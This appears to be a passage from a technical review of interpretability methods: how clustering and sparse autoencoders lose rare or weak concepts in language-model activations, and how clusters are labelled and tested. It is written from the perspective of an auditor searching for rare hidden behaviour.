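*K-medoids* requires every prototype to be one of the data points and usually minimises the sum of plain distances instead of squared ones. Plain distances are worse for a rare category that is far away. If C has to share the prototype at 0, it adds 100 × 5 = 500 to the total, while giving A a second prototype removes about 3,250. By this measure, C would have to be more than 30 units away to get its own prototype, compared with about 8 with squared distances.

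K-medoids is better at keeping a prototype at C if one starts there. The cluster around the prototype at 5 has 62 members from A and 100 from C, and the median of these 162 values is still 5, so updating the prototype doesn't move it. However, the standard program, Partitioning Around Medoids, also tries replacing each prototype with other activations. Moving this prototype to 1.2 lowers the total from about 7,940 to 6,110, so the program would make that change, leaving C without a prototype. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* lists this program and Ward's method among those that show the uniform effect.

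In 2016, Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo proposed showing readers *criticisms* alongside the prototypes. Criticisms are data points that the prototypes represent badly. For each point x, the method computes

(average similarity of x to all the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

and picks points where this difference is large in either direction, with an extra term that favours variety. Similarity usually falls off with distance, for example as e^(−distance²/2).

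This is helpful for an auditor, but the first average again depends on frequency. C makes up 1% of the data, so even if no prototype is near it, the difference there is only about 0.011. With the two prototypes that k-means found, at −0.72 and 0.97, the difference at −2.5 is about 0.043, so the first criticism would come from A's lower tail. C would stand out only once there were enough prototypes to represent A well.

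Ranking activations by their distance to the nearest prototype works better here. C is 4.0 units from its prototype, while A's most extreme members are typically about 3 units from theirs, so the hundred activations farthest from their prototypes would be almost exactly C. With fifty directions, however, several hundred members of A would be farther from their prototype than a typical member of C.

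### Entitlement by group size

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) treats clustering as a fairness problem, with data points as people who each want a prototype nearby. With n points and k prototypes, any group of at least n/k points is entitled to a prototype. A clustering is *proportional* if there is no group of that size whose members would all be closer to a single new prototype than to their nearest existing ones.

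The example that motivates the proportional rule has three groups with equal numbers of points. One group is widely spread, and the other two are compact, close together and far from the first. With k = 3, minimizing squared error places two prototypes in the wide group and leaves one for the two compact groups to share. A group can therefore lose its own prototype even if it isn't rare. The proportional rule prevents this without requiring anyone to specify in advance which groups need protection.

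Proportional fairness entitles a rare category to a prototype only when k is large. In the running example, C's 100 members are entitled to one only when k is at least 101, and a hundred activations in a million would need k = 10,000. C's distance from A doesn't affect this threshold, whereas k-means gives C its own prototype at a much smaller k if C is far enough away. By the rough formula for repeated halving, proportional fairness protects C better than k-means only if C is within about 0.8 standard deviations of A's centre.

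Chen and colleagues consider it an advantage that outliers aren't guaranteed a prototype. In one of their examples, two points lie at position a and two at position b, one unit away, while single points c and d are extremely far from everything else. With k = 3, a proportional clustering must put prototypes at a and b, which leaves either c or d without one nearby. K-means would use one prototype for a and b together and give c and d one each, which an auditor would almost certainly prefer.

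A perfectly proportional clustering doesn't always exist, so the algorithm *Greedy Capture* uses a relaxed rule. A group has a valid complaint only if a new prototype would be closer to every member by more than a given factor. Greedy Capture guarantees a factor of 1 + √2, or about 2.4. It grows a ball around every possible prototype at the same speed. When a ball contains n/k uncaptured points, the algorithm makes its centre a prototype and removes those points. The balls around existing prototypes keep growing and capture more points. *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2026) still cites this factor as the guarantee for arbitrary distances, with better bounds in special cases.

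With k = 101 in the running example, Greedy Capture chooses C first, because a ball of radius zero already contains all 100 of its members. With k = 2, it needs 5,050 points per prototype. A ball near 0 reaches that number at a radius of about 0.68. As this ball keeps growing, it captures more points before any other ball can collect 5,050 of those remaining, so the algorithm chooses only one of the two allowed prototypes.

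The definition doesn't restrict where spare prototypes go. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) criticises this freedom with an example of a large group at one point and a small group at another. Giving the small group ten prototypes and the large group one satisfies the definition, because every member of the large group already has a prototype at distance zero. The objection is fair if the prototypes are parks or public services. For an auditor, the freedom is useful, since adding a prototype can only shorten distances and so never creates a new complaint. In the running example, the spare prototype could go to the activation farthest from 0, which is in C.

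## When one activation carries several concepts

A French word for a colour belongs to at least two categories, French words and colour words. The clustering methods described so far assign its activation to a single prototype, which can represent one of these categories or their combination. Even a common category can therefore be lost. For example, French words can account for a third of all activations without being the majority in any cluster. Below, *concept* means a category that can share an activation with other categories.

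### One active entry or several

K-means and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both rebuild an activation x from a dictionary of vectors d₁, d₂ and so on:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

In k-means, the dictionary consists of the centroids. The weight z is 1 for the nearest centroid and 0 for the others, so the rebuilt activation is that centroid. In an SAE, several weights are non-zero, and each can be any positive number. L0 is the number of non-zero weights, so k-means is a sparse code with L0 = 1 and its one non-zero weight fixed at 1.

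With 1,000 centroids, k-means can produce 1,000 different rebuilt activations. An SAE with 1,000 latents and L0 = 3 can combine its latents in about 166 million ways, before counting differences in their weights. But each latent describes only part of an activation, so a reader has to combine three labels and assume that together they describe the whole.

### Frequent but weak

Rumbelow uses the colour word to explain how a partition treats an activation that carries several concepts. The activation carries a large amount of a colour, a smaller amount of a language and a still smaller amount of a grammatical role. So coarse regions separate colours, finer ones separate languages within each colour, and the finest separate grammatical roles within each of those.

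For example, suppose every activation is a sum of 4 units in the direction of one of eight colours, 2 units in the direction of one of three languages, and 1 unit in the direction of one of three roles. All 14 directions are at right angles to each other, and all 72 combinations are equally common. The squared distance between two activations is 4² + 4² = 32 if they differ only in colour, 8 if they differ only in language, and 2 if they differ only in role.

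The table shows the best k-means solution for three values of k, the number of prototypes. *Variance explained* is the fraction by which the total squared error falls when each activation is approximated by its nearest prototype instead of the overall average.

| Budget k | What each cluster contains | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | One colour, all languages and roles | 81% |
| 24 | One colour in one language, all roles | 96% |
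| 72 | One colour in one language and one role | 100% |

With k = 8, the clustering explains 81% of the variance, but French is lost because it makes up only a third of every cluster. With k = 24, French is split across eight clusters, one per colour. An SAE could reconstruct every activation exactly with 14 latents, one of them for French, and three active at a time (L0 = 3). A fourth concept with three possible values would raise the number of combinations to 216, but the number of latents only to 17.

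Rumbelow found the same pattern in a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt contained a number, a colour in brackets and a second colour, as in "40 (blue) red". At a coarse setting, Exemplar Partitioning produced three regions, one for each final colour. At a finer setting, it produced six, one for each ordered pair of colours. In another version, yellow appeared in half of the prompts, but only in brackets. The coarse setting produced one region for red and one for blue, and the finer setting split each by the colour in brackets, but yellow never got a region of its own.

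In the three-colour version, the nearest prototype always matched the final colour, the second nearest matched the colour in brackets, and the third matched the absent colour. Recording the distances to all the prototypes can therefore recover a background concept that the assignment alone discards, at least in a case this simple.

Merging a rare category into another cluster adds little squared error because the category has few members. Merging away a weak concept also adds little, because the concept moves its members only a short distance. With n activations per colour, separating French from the other languages within one colour reduces squared error by about 1.3n, while keeping two colours apart reduces it by 16n.

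Most remedies for rare categories don't work for weak concepts. Rebalancing the sample helps a rare category, but it would do little for French: raising its share of the activations from a third to half would only increase the saving from 1.3n to 1.5n. One extra prototype can be enough for a rare category, but French needs one for each of the eight colours. Looking at the worst-fitted activations doesn't help either, because with k = 8 every activation in this dataset is equally far from its prototype.

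Clustering in stages works here. Subtracting each activation's colour centroid and clustering the remainders recovers the languages with three prototypes. Subtracting the language prototypes and clustering again recovers the roles with three more. The three stages use 14 prototypes in total, the same as the number of latents, and together form a code with L0 = 3. In a real network, the parts may overlap or change size with context, so the remainders would be messier.

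### How much a single entry keeps

An informal experiment compared k-means with published SAEs on two layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 numbers per activation. It used about 4,000 or 16,000 prototypes to match the number of latents in the SAEs. K-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance, which was comparable to the simplest SAEs. Better SAEs often explained more than 90%.

The first version of this result put k-means at up to 90% explained variance, which only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched. A reader who tried to reproduce it got 60%, or 72% with the original formula. The original calculation failed to subtract the average activation, which made little difference, and defined explained variance differently from the SAE figures, which mattered more. A replication on GPT-2 then found about 87% for 3,072 centroids and 95% for an SAE with L0 = 32. In the corrected figures,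 k-means explains less variance than good SAEs, but the gap is fairly small for a code with one active entry.

It's less clear what a high figure implies about the activations. In a preliminary check, k-means also explained 70 to 85% of the variance in random data, but nobody had verified the code. For normally distributed data spread evenly over d directions, a bound from information theory shows that k prototypes can explain at most 1 − k^(−2/d) of the variance, which is under 4% when d = 512 and k = 16,384. If the check was correct, its random data must therefore have had most of their variance in a few directions. The same may well be true of real activations, in which case k-means could explain much of their variance without finding any meaningful groups.

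Explained variance is also a poor measure of how well weak concepts are captured, as the 81% in the colour example shows. Testing for particular concepts is more informative. Rumbelow used the 500-concept benchmark AxBench on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. Each concept comes with 144 short texts for choosing a detector and 72 for testing it, and half of the texts in each set contain the concept. For every region, Rumbelow scored a text by the highest similarity between any of its tokens and the region's average direction. For each concept, Rumbelow then chose as the detector the region that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it in the first set.

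The measure is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Dictionary size | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on labelled activations | – | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, region averages | 5,796 | 0.937 |
| Classifier that sees only which words occur | – | 0.931 |
| SAE, best latent chosen in the same way | 16,384 | 0.911 |
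| Exemplar Partitioning, exemplars | 5,796 | 0.832 |

This is a good result for directions that come from clustering, especially since AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions of SAE latents. But it isn't really a test of L0 = 1, because the score depends on similarity to a region's average, and a text can score highly for a region that contains none of its tokens. Exemplars did worse than the SAE, and 0.937 was the best of ten configurations. The word-based classifier's 0.931 suggests that many of the concepts can be detected from vocabulary alone. The benchmark also doesn't test detection when a concept is rare, because half of the test texts contain the concept.

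In another test, Rumbelow used a linear classifier to predict properties of a text, such as its topic, sentiment or language, from the share of its tokens assigned to each region. With 203 regions, it reached 82% of the accuracy of a classifier that used the average activation. This rose to 85% with 1,193 regions, 89% with 5,129 and 90.5% with 20,295.

These percentages somewhat overstate how much was kept, because guessing alone gives substantial accuracy. With 203 regions the accuracies were 0.786 and 0.959. If guessing gives 0.5, the regions kept about 62% of the improvement over guessing, and the largest dictionary kept about 80% by the same calculation. Pooling many tokens also helps, because a single assignment among 203 regions carries at most 7.7 bits, while the share of tokens in each region over a whole text carries much more.

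The benchmark RAVEL tests more directly whether a method can separate concepts in the same activation. It measures how often an intervention changes the intended attribute of something and how well it preserves the others. Exemplar Partitioning with 203 regions averaged below 0.3 across the two measures, and scored about 0.05 on changing the intended attribute. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 0.76 for a published SAE on the same model and layer. That SAE had 524,288 latents, so dictionary size could explain part of the gap. Still, a low score is expected when L0 = 1, because replacing one prototype with another changes every concept in which they differ.

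### Why rare latents learn slowly

SAEs don't need a separate entry for every combination, but they can still lose rare concepts. One reason is the way they learn. Suppose a latent's direction is d, the correct direction is d*, and the latent is active with weight 1 on a share ρ of activations. It contributes an error only when it is active. Taking half the squared error as the loss, the average is

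½ρ‖d − d*‖²

A training step of size η therefore moves d towards d* by ηρ times the remaining gap. Vafaii and colleagues describe this scaling by ρ. With η = 0.1, a latent active on one activation in ten halves its gap in about 69 steps, while one active on one in 10,000 takes about 69,000.

Many SAE researchers use the optimizer Adam, which adjusts the step size for each number it trains. This reduces the disadvantage but doesn't remove it. Suppose the frequencies of 10,000 latents are inversely proportional to their rank, so the rarest is 10,000 times rarer than the most common. Under simplifying assumptions, Vafaii and colleagues show that the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 10,000 times as long to learn as the fastest with ordinary gradient steps, and at least 100 times as long with Adam.

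BeFOND, an SAE-like method, approximately divides the frequency factor out of each update. The proof that rare and common latents then learn at the same rate assumes that certain statistics of the model and the data match exactly. Even at equal rates, a rare latent's direction still depends on few activations, so it is probably noisier than a common latent's.

BeFOND also chooses the active latents differently. If the directions for French and Spanish overlap, a strongly French activation also gets a high score for Spanish. Many SAEs compute each score from one fixed projection of the activation. Vafaii and colleagues prove that a single projection generally can't give the exact probability that an overlapping concept is present. BeFOND instead revises the scores repeatedly, subtracting what the other active latents account for.

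In a test on artificial data with 16,384 known features and the same number of latents, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of the features better than the SAEs it was compared with. The advantage held over three starting points. This is good evidence that rare features are learnable when there are enough latents for all of them. But even the rarest features occurred about once in 2,000 inputs, and the auditor's hundred activations in a million are five times rarer.

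The tests on Gemma-2-2B's activations support the method more generally but don't measure rare concepts separately. At 524,288 latents, single-latent classifiers had an accuracy of 0.789 with BeFOND and 0.774 with the best ordinary SAE trained on the same amount of text. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as one common type of SAE.

### Frequent concepts take latents from rare ones

Even with unlimited training time, a dictionary that is too small has to leave out some concepts. An SAE's reconstruction error is a sum over activations, like the squared error in k-means, so a latent for category C of the running example reduces the error on only 100 activations, whereas another latent for A can reduce it on thousands.

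*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) measured how SAEs divide their latents between common and rare content. Its artificial data had 10 groups of 80 features each, and the most common group occurred ten times as often as the rarest. The SAE had only 80 latents for the 800 features. The number of latents matched to each group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency to the power of 1.4.

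By that formula, the most common group gets about 38 of the 80 latents, compared with about 27 if shares were proportional to frequency. The rarest gets 1.5 instead of about 2.7. In k-means with a very large budget, the exponent is below 1, so rare categories get more than their proportional share. The comparison is only suggestive, because Song and colleagues studied a small dictionary and the k-means result doesn't hold for small budgets.

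They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the language model Pythia-160M from different random starting points, then matched the latents between runs. The average similarity of the matched directions was 0.964 for the most frequent latents but only 0.514 for the rarest, those active 0.1 to 2.4 times per million tokens. The rarest group had just 127 latents, and their similarities varied widely. Matched latents with a similarity around 0.5 usually have different meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions 4.1 out of 10 on average for pairs between about 0.34 and 0.58, compared with 8.3 for closer pairs.

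An obvious response is to train a larger dictionary. The best-known early evidence comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which trained SAEs with up to millions of latents. According to *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024), these SAEs had latents for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but none for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. The results imply that a concept found once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary of about a billion latents. This estimate was extrapolated from the SAEs of the time, and training methods have changed since.

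Muhamed and colleagues proposed specialised SAEs instead. They start with a few examples from a domain, retrieve similar documents from a large collection, and continue training a general SAE on them. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens of examples to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text. They counted a word from physics papers as covered if it was among the ten words that at least one latent made most likely. The specialised SAE covered clearly more of the rare words than an SAE given further training on general text. This evidence is indirect, because a latent can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

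Specialised SAEs also helped remove gender cues from a classifier that predicted people's professions. The classifier's training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Replacing general SAEs with specialised ones raised accuracy by 12.5% for the group with the lowest accuracy. Five example biographies were enough to find the extra training text.

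A second idea of theirs changes the objective. Instead of averaging the losses L₁ to L_N in a batch, it minimises

(1/t) · log[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N))/N]

If 99 activations have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 25, the average is 1.24. With t = 1, this *tilted* loss is about 20.4, so the badly rebuilt activation dominates. The tilted loss is close to the average when t is near 0 and approaches the largest loss as t grows. Like the k-center objective, it emphasizes outliers as much as rare concepts. The improvement on the profession task came from SAEs trained with the ordinary average.

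Specialised SAEs are useful when an auditor has a domain in mind, such as deception. They help less with behaviour nobody has thought of, because the auditor must supply the first examples.

### Rare latents that switch off

A latent can also learn a rare concept and then fail to activate when the concept appears. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in *TopK* SAEs, which score every latent and keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. The paper measured *sensitivity*, the probability that a latent active on one text is still active on a paraphrase of it.

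They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three limits on L0, using three random starting points for each combination. The table shows averages for rare latents, which they defined as active on 0.5 to 5% of activations.

| Limit on L0 | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with almost no gap at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

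Sensitivity fell by 14.8 percentage points as the limit rose from 32 to 128, but barely changed with dictionary size. Reconstruction improved as the limit rose, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction error would have chosen the least reliable setting.

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the cutoff. When an SAE keeps only the 128 highest-scoring latents, the scores of the 128th and 129th are often nearly equal, and a small change in wording can swap them. In one example, a rare latent ranked 128th on the original text and 155th on the paraphrase. Among the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it.

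The explanation is convincing for these SAEs, but the size of the effect is less certain. The comparison used 148 pairs of texts, and the test averaged each text's token activations before applying the SAE. The set of rare latents also changed with the L0 setting, since a higher L0 makes the average latent active more often. Some latents may represent particular words, in which case they should switch off after a paraphrase. The averages also exclude latents active on less than 0.5% of activations, which were too infrequent to include but might matter most to an auditor.

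Huang and colleagues also added a training penalty that applied when a latent active on the original text fell below its closest competitors on the paraphrase. On 1,712 new pairs, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The penalty helped slightly on a Qwen model and not at all on a Gemma model, where fewer scores were close to the cutoff.

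### A deliberately small sparse autoencoder

Venhoff and colleagues sorted reasoning sentences with SAEs small enough for a person to read in full. They assumed that a sentence serves one to three functions, such as backtracking, so they used TopK SAEs with a low limit on L0. The number of latents set the number of categories.

They tried ten dictionary sizes, from 5 to 50 in steps of 5, at six layers of each of nine reasoning models. A language model wrote a title and description for every latent, and each configuration received the average of three scores:

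- Consistency measured how accurately a language model could sort sentences using the titles and descriptions.
- Completeness measured how confident it was in assigning sentences to their categories.
- Independence was the share of category pairs that it judged clearly different.

The average of the three is the quality score used to choose 5 to 15 categories for each model. In one model with 15 categories, 14 of the descriptions matched one written by a person. This is better evidence that the labels are accurate than that the list is complete.

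When Venhoff and colleagues retrained the 15-latent SAE from five random starting points, 93.3% of the latents on average had a close match in another run, compared with a figure of about 30% that they cite for large SAEs. Some of this stability probably comes from leaving out rare content. Fifteen latents have to cover the strongest and most frequent patterns, and Song and colleagues found that the latents for such patterns are the most consistent between runs.

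They then tested whether the categories explained what a reasoning model had learned beyond the ordinary language model it started from. For each category, they trained a vector that pushed the ordinary model towards that kind of step. Where the two models' next-token predictions differed, the reasoning model's strongest latent determined which vector to add. This closed about 76% of the performance gap on mathematics problems for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for models trained on another model's worked solutions.

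The 76% result suggests that the categories capture something useful about how those models reason. But using only the strongest latent at each position turns the SAE back into a clustering with L0 = 1, so the experiment shows that a few categories can be useful one at a time. It doesn't test whether the combinations matter.

### Regions with their own directions

Shafran and colleagues proposed a model between clustering and SAEs in *From Directions to Regions* (2026). It is a *mixture of factor analysers*, which, as Rumbelow notes, learns a centroid and a covariance for each region. The covariance describes how the members of a region vary around its centroid. In this type of model, most of the variation follows a few directions specific to the region:

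x ≈ μ + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Here μ is the region's centroid, the vectors w are its local directions, and the amounts a differ between activations.

In the colour example, eight regions could represent the colours. Describing three languages and three roles within a colour takes four local directions, so the model has 8 centroids and 32 directions. These 40 vectors are fewer than the 72 prototypes of the finest clustering but more than the SAE's 14 latents. The model also learns the difference between French and the other languages separately in each region, and a reader has to notice that eight sets of directions describe the same concept. The repetition would be useful if language affected activations differently for different colours.

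Mixture models of this kind also treat rare categories differently from k-means, because they fit the spread of each region as well as its centre. In the running example, a single normal distribution already describes category A, so dividing A in half barely improves the fit. A separate region for C raises the log-likelihood, which the model maximises, by about 560, even if C's region has the same spread as A's. With k = 2, C would therefore get its own region, unlike in k-means.

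That advantage depends on the common category being close to normally distributed. If A had an irregular shape, a second region could describe it better, and the gain would again grow with the number of activations in A. The spread of a rare region is also hard to estimate. A hundred activations give a reasonable average, but they can't reliably determine how a vector with 1,536 entries varies unless the model lets it vary in only a few local directions.

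## How clusters are labelled

To label a cluster, a researcher typically shows about twenty of its members, each with the surrounding text, to a person or a language model and asks what the members have in common. The researcher then tests the answer on members and non-members that the labeller hasn't seen. Researchers label SAE latents in much the same way, using the texts on which each latent is most active.

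In the running example, one cluster contains about 4,510 activations from A and 100 from C. Whether its label mentions C depends largely on which members the labeller sees.

### Choosing which members to show

Labellers often see the members nearest the prototype, because these are the most typical. Here the prototype is at 0.97, where A is dense, so the 20 nearest members all come from A and lie within about 0.004 of it. C is 4.03 away, and in a list sorted by distance, all 4,510 members of A come before any member of C.

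A random choice is only slightly better, because 20 random members miss C about 64% of the time. A reader needs about 135 random members for a 95% chance of seeing at least one from C, and about 280 for a 95% chance of seeing three, which would be harder to dismiss as noise. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of seeing a category that makes up a share s of the cluster requires about 3/s random members. For a category of 100 unusual activations in a cluster of 20,000, the reader would need about 600.

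A researcher can also divide the cluster into distance bands and show a few members from each. This works only if the bands have equal width. With five such bands between distance 0 and 4.03, the bands hold about 3,970, 484, 46, 3 and 100 members, from the inside out, and the outermost is almost entirely C. If the bands instead hold equal numbers of members, C makes up 100 of the 922 in the outermost band, and a random sample of four from it contains no members of C 63% of the time.

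The table shows how many of the 20 members shown come from C, on average. For the last column, we again assume that both categories have variance 1 in each of fifty directions.

| Members shown | One direction | Fifty directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Random 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 from each of five bands with equal numbers | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 from each of five bands of equal width | 4 | 2 to 3 |
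| Farthest 20 | 20 | about 10 |

Showing the labeller the members farthest from the cluster's centre is the most reliable way to find the hidden category C, but they are a poor basis for the main label, because in a cluster with no hidden category they are only A's outliers. It seems best to write the label from typical members and then check separately whether the farthest members fit it.

Some researchers summarise a cluster's members by counting tokens. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, gave a language model each cluster's 20 most frequent tokens, four of them in context, and ten predicted next tokens. They treat the resulting labels as hypotheses. The token counts cover more of the cluster than 20 individual members would, but a rare category appears only if one of its tokens is among the 20 most frequent.

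### Showing members in context

A token is often ambiguous without its surroundings. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) used k-means to sort the activations of models trained on program code into 350 clusters, and used GPT-4o, a language model, to label them. Their early prompts listed the tokens without the code, and GPT-4o labelled "<" as an opening bracket when the code used it to constrain a type. They then added context, worked examples and notes on common confusions to the prompts.

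In the Qwen2.5-7B run, the labeller saw up to 25 tokens on either side of the marked token. That is enough to tell most word senses apart, but an activation can depend on anything earlier in the text. If a phrase at the start of a long prompt triggers a hidden behaviour and the marked token comes 300 tokens later, the labeller may see only the ordinary words around that token.

The same problem arises in image networks that mix information between distant patches, because the patch at an activation's position may not have caused it. Kim and colleagues therefore compute which pixels drove each activation and use that region of the image as the label. For text, the equivalent would be to highlight the earlier tokens that most influenced the activation.

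Activations were also sampled in proportion to their contribution to the network's final output, so that sky and grass wouldn't dominate the sample. This could help an auditor find a rare feature that changes the network's answer, but it would make a rare feature with little influence on the output even harder to find.

### People as labellers

In the BERT study by Dalvi and colleagues, three annotators labelled each cluster by hand. They saw the cluster as a word cloud, with more frequent words in larger type, along with sentences containing the words. If they judged the cluster meaningful, they gave it a name or chose one from a growing list of existing names. Names could have several levels, such as "semantic: entertainment: sport: ice hockey", and a cluster could have more than one name.

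A word cloud makes rare words hard to see. If A and C were single words, C would be about 1/45 the size of A. Dalvi and colleagues largely avoided this by dropping words with more than ten occurrences before clustering.

Annotators agreed reasonably well on which clusters were meaningful, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But this figure compares each annotator with the final answers, which their own answers helped determine, so agreement between independent readers was probably lower. It also doesn't measure agreement on the clusters' names.

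The instructions also influenced the labels. They told annotators to consider meaning first and grammar second, and 152 of the 174 labels describe meaning. A grammatical description may have fit some of those clusters equally well. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, notes the wide range of possible descriptions, from words that begin with "anti-" to direct objects to names of capital cities.

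Dalvi and colleagues then trained a classifier to assign word occurrences in new text to the labelled clusters. They kept only its most confident assignments, which gave nearly a million labelled occurrences. Any minority in a cluster would receive the majority's label in such a dataset, and later users would have no sign that it differed.

### Language models as labellers

Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, had ChatGPT label the same BERT clusters. Human judges found 90.7% of its labels acceptable, and rated 75.5% as equal to or better than the human ones. ChatGPT had more trouble with clusters whose words shared spelling or grammar instead of meaning.

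Sharma and colleagues found something similar for code. Undergraduates with Java experience had labelled 500 clusters, and an expert compared their labels with GPT-4o's. With the improved prompts, the expert accepted 95.8% of GPT-4o's labels. The expert preferred GPT-4o's descriptions of meaning to the students' in 83.2% of cases, but its descriptions of syntax in only 38.4%. This is weaker evidence than the BERT comparison because there was only one rater, who already knew the set of tags the researchers wanted to use.

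Both studies suggest that language models are good enough to label thousands of clusters, which would be impractical for people. But an acceptable label can still leave out a minority of the cluster's members. In the running example, anyone who compared the label "A" with typical members of the cluster would accept it, and a human labeller who saw the same 20 members would have written a similar label.

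Rare content can also be lost when researchers standardize the labels. Sharma and colleagues reduced 1,724 raw labels to 43 standard tags, partly based on how often each label occurred. The tags are much easier to read and compare across models, but a label that occurred only once could easily be placed under a broader tag. An auditor should keep the raw labels and search them as well.

### Reading a label from the prototype

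A researcher can also label a cluster without showing any members, by finding which tokens its prototype resembles. To predict the next token, a language model multiplies its last activation by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The *logit lens* applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. For a prototype p, token t gets the score

score(t) = uₜ · p

where uₜ is the token's row. The tokens with the highest scores serve as the label. Rumbelow labels regions this way and shows the exemplar's source text next to them, and some of these labels pointed to words that models had learned to hide.

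When each prototype is labelled with its highest-scoring tokens, centring the activations (subtracting their mean) makes the labels more specific. Without centring, the component that all activations share adds the same amount to a token's score for every prototype, so the same tokens may appear in many labels.

A token's score for a centroid is the average of its scores for the members, because the dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products. A token that scores 10 on every member of C and 0 on every member of A therefore scores 10 × 100/4,610, or about 0.22, for the centroid. A token that scores only 1 on every member of A and 0 on every member of C scores about 0.98 and ranks well above it. (Most models rescale an activation before computing these dot products, so the calculation is approximate.) An exemplar's label describes only one activation. If the exemplar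 comes from A, the label doesn't describe C, and if it comes from C, the label is wrong for 98% of the members.

The logit lens shows what the model is about to output, which may differ from what the cluster's tokens have in common. For example, a cluster of occurrences of the word "New" might get the label "York". Another method, *embedding similarity*, compares the cluster's prototype with the vectors the model uses to represent its input tokens. It should work better in early layers, where activations still resemble those vectors, and for clusters based on the current word.

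Most clusters may be better explained by their own tokens than by the predicted next tokens. Specht and colleagues had a language model judge which of the two explained each cluster better. It chose the cluster's own tokens for 93.4% of clusters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96.3% in Qwen3-8B. Both kinds of evidence mattered for the rest, and such clusters were more common in later layers. Predictions alone explained no cluster in either model. The judge may have favoured the current tokens because they are easier to interpret, but the result is a good reason not to rely on the logit lens alone.

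### Contrast with neighbouring clusters

Labels can each be accurate and still fail to tell clusters apart. For example, BERT has separate clusters for percentages and sums of money, but both could be labelled "decimal numbers". A labeller who sees members of both clusters and has to say how they differ is much less likely to miss the distinction.

Dalvi and colleagues also asked annotators whether a cluster and its nearest relative in the tree would make sense together, and they said yes for 142 of 187 pairs. *ConceptX* (2022), which describes the annotation platform, gives the example of Hindu names and Muslim names, which together form a broader cluster of names. A "yes" suggests that the split refines a real category, though the split may also be arbitrary. In the running example, joining the two clusters would recover nearly all of A, and an annotator would say they belong together without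 noticing C.

Comparing the clusters isn't enough by itself to reveal C. If the labeller compares 20 random members from each cluster, the samples still contain no members of C 64% of the time, and the label will then describe how the upper half of A differs from the lower half.

Counting tokens over all the members is more effective. Suppose that C consists of occurrences of one word, which makes up 2.2% of this cluster and never appears in its neighbour, while most of A's words appear in both. If the researcher ranks words by their share of this cluster divided by their share of the neighbour, C's word is at or near the top, even though it would be far down a ranking by frequency. The researcher needs to set a minimum count, perhaps 20, because any word that occurs once in this cluster and never in the neighbour also has an infinite ratio. This method doesn't help when the rare category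 is an unusual use of ordinary words.

### Testing a label

To test a label, a researcher gives a judge the label and a mix of unseen members and non-members of the cluster, without saying which are which. The judge marks the ones that fit. Without non-members, a vague label such as "English words" would score well on many clusters because it fits nearly every member.

The score depends just as much on the choice of non-members. Suppose the label is "A" and the judge never makes mistakes. With 100 random members and 100 non-members from unrelated clusters, the judge marks about 98 of the members and none of the non-members, so the score is 99%. If the non-members come from the neighbouring cluster, which is the other half of A, they all fit the label too, and the score drops to 49%. The low score correctly indicates that k-means has split A in two, which suggests that prototypes may be missing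 elsewhere.

Neither score reveals C, which lowers the label's score by only about one percentage point. It is more useful to read the individual failures. Suppose a realistic judge wrongly rejects 2% of A's members and correctly rejects all of C's. In a random sample of 500 members, it would reject about 10 from A and 11 from C. An auditor who read those 21 rejections would find that about half belonged to the same unexpected category. With thousands of clusters, testing 500 members of each would take a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with the clusters whose farthest members look odd.

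Automatically matching clusters with known categories can also miss rare ones. A cluster of 4,610 can meet the 90% threshold that Dalvi and colleagues used even if 461 of its members belong to something else. Sharma and colleagues tried thresholds up to 95%, which would still allow 230 such members.

Another option is to leave some activations unlabelled. Specht and colleagues used a method that forms clusters only where activations are dense and treats the rest as noise. Typically only about 45% of tokens ended up in a cluster. This avoids giving distant activations a misleading label, and an auditor can see how many tokens were left out. However, they required at least 50 tokens per cluster in a sample of 100,000, so a category with fewer than 50 tokens in the sample could not form its own cluster.

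### A judge test on the Qwen clusters

The Qwen2.5-7B run tested whether clusters are coherent enough to label. For each cluster, the test used the 20 distinct snippets whose marked tokens had activations nearest the centroid. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then received two sets of 20 snippets, one from a single cluster and the other with one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. It had to pick the set that belonged together, so guessing would be right half the time.

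In 500 trials per setting, the judge was right about 97% of the time for clusters and about 79% for the latents of an SAE, a gap far too large to be due to chance. If it recognised some sets with certainty and guessed on the rest, it recognised about 94% of the clusters and 58% of the latents.

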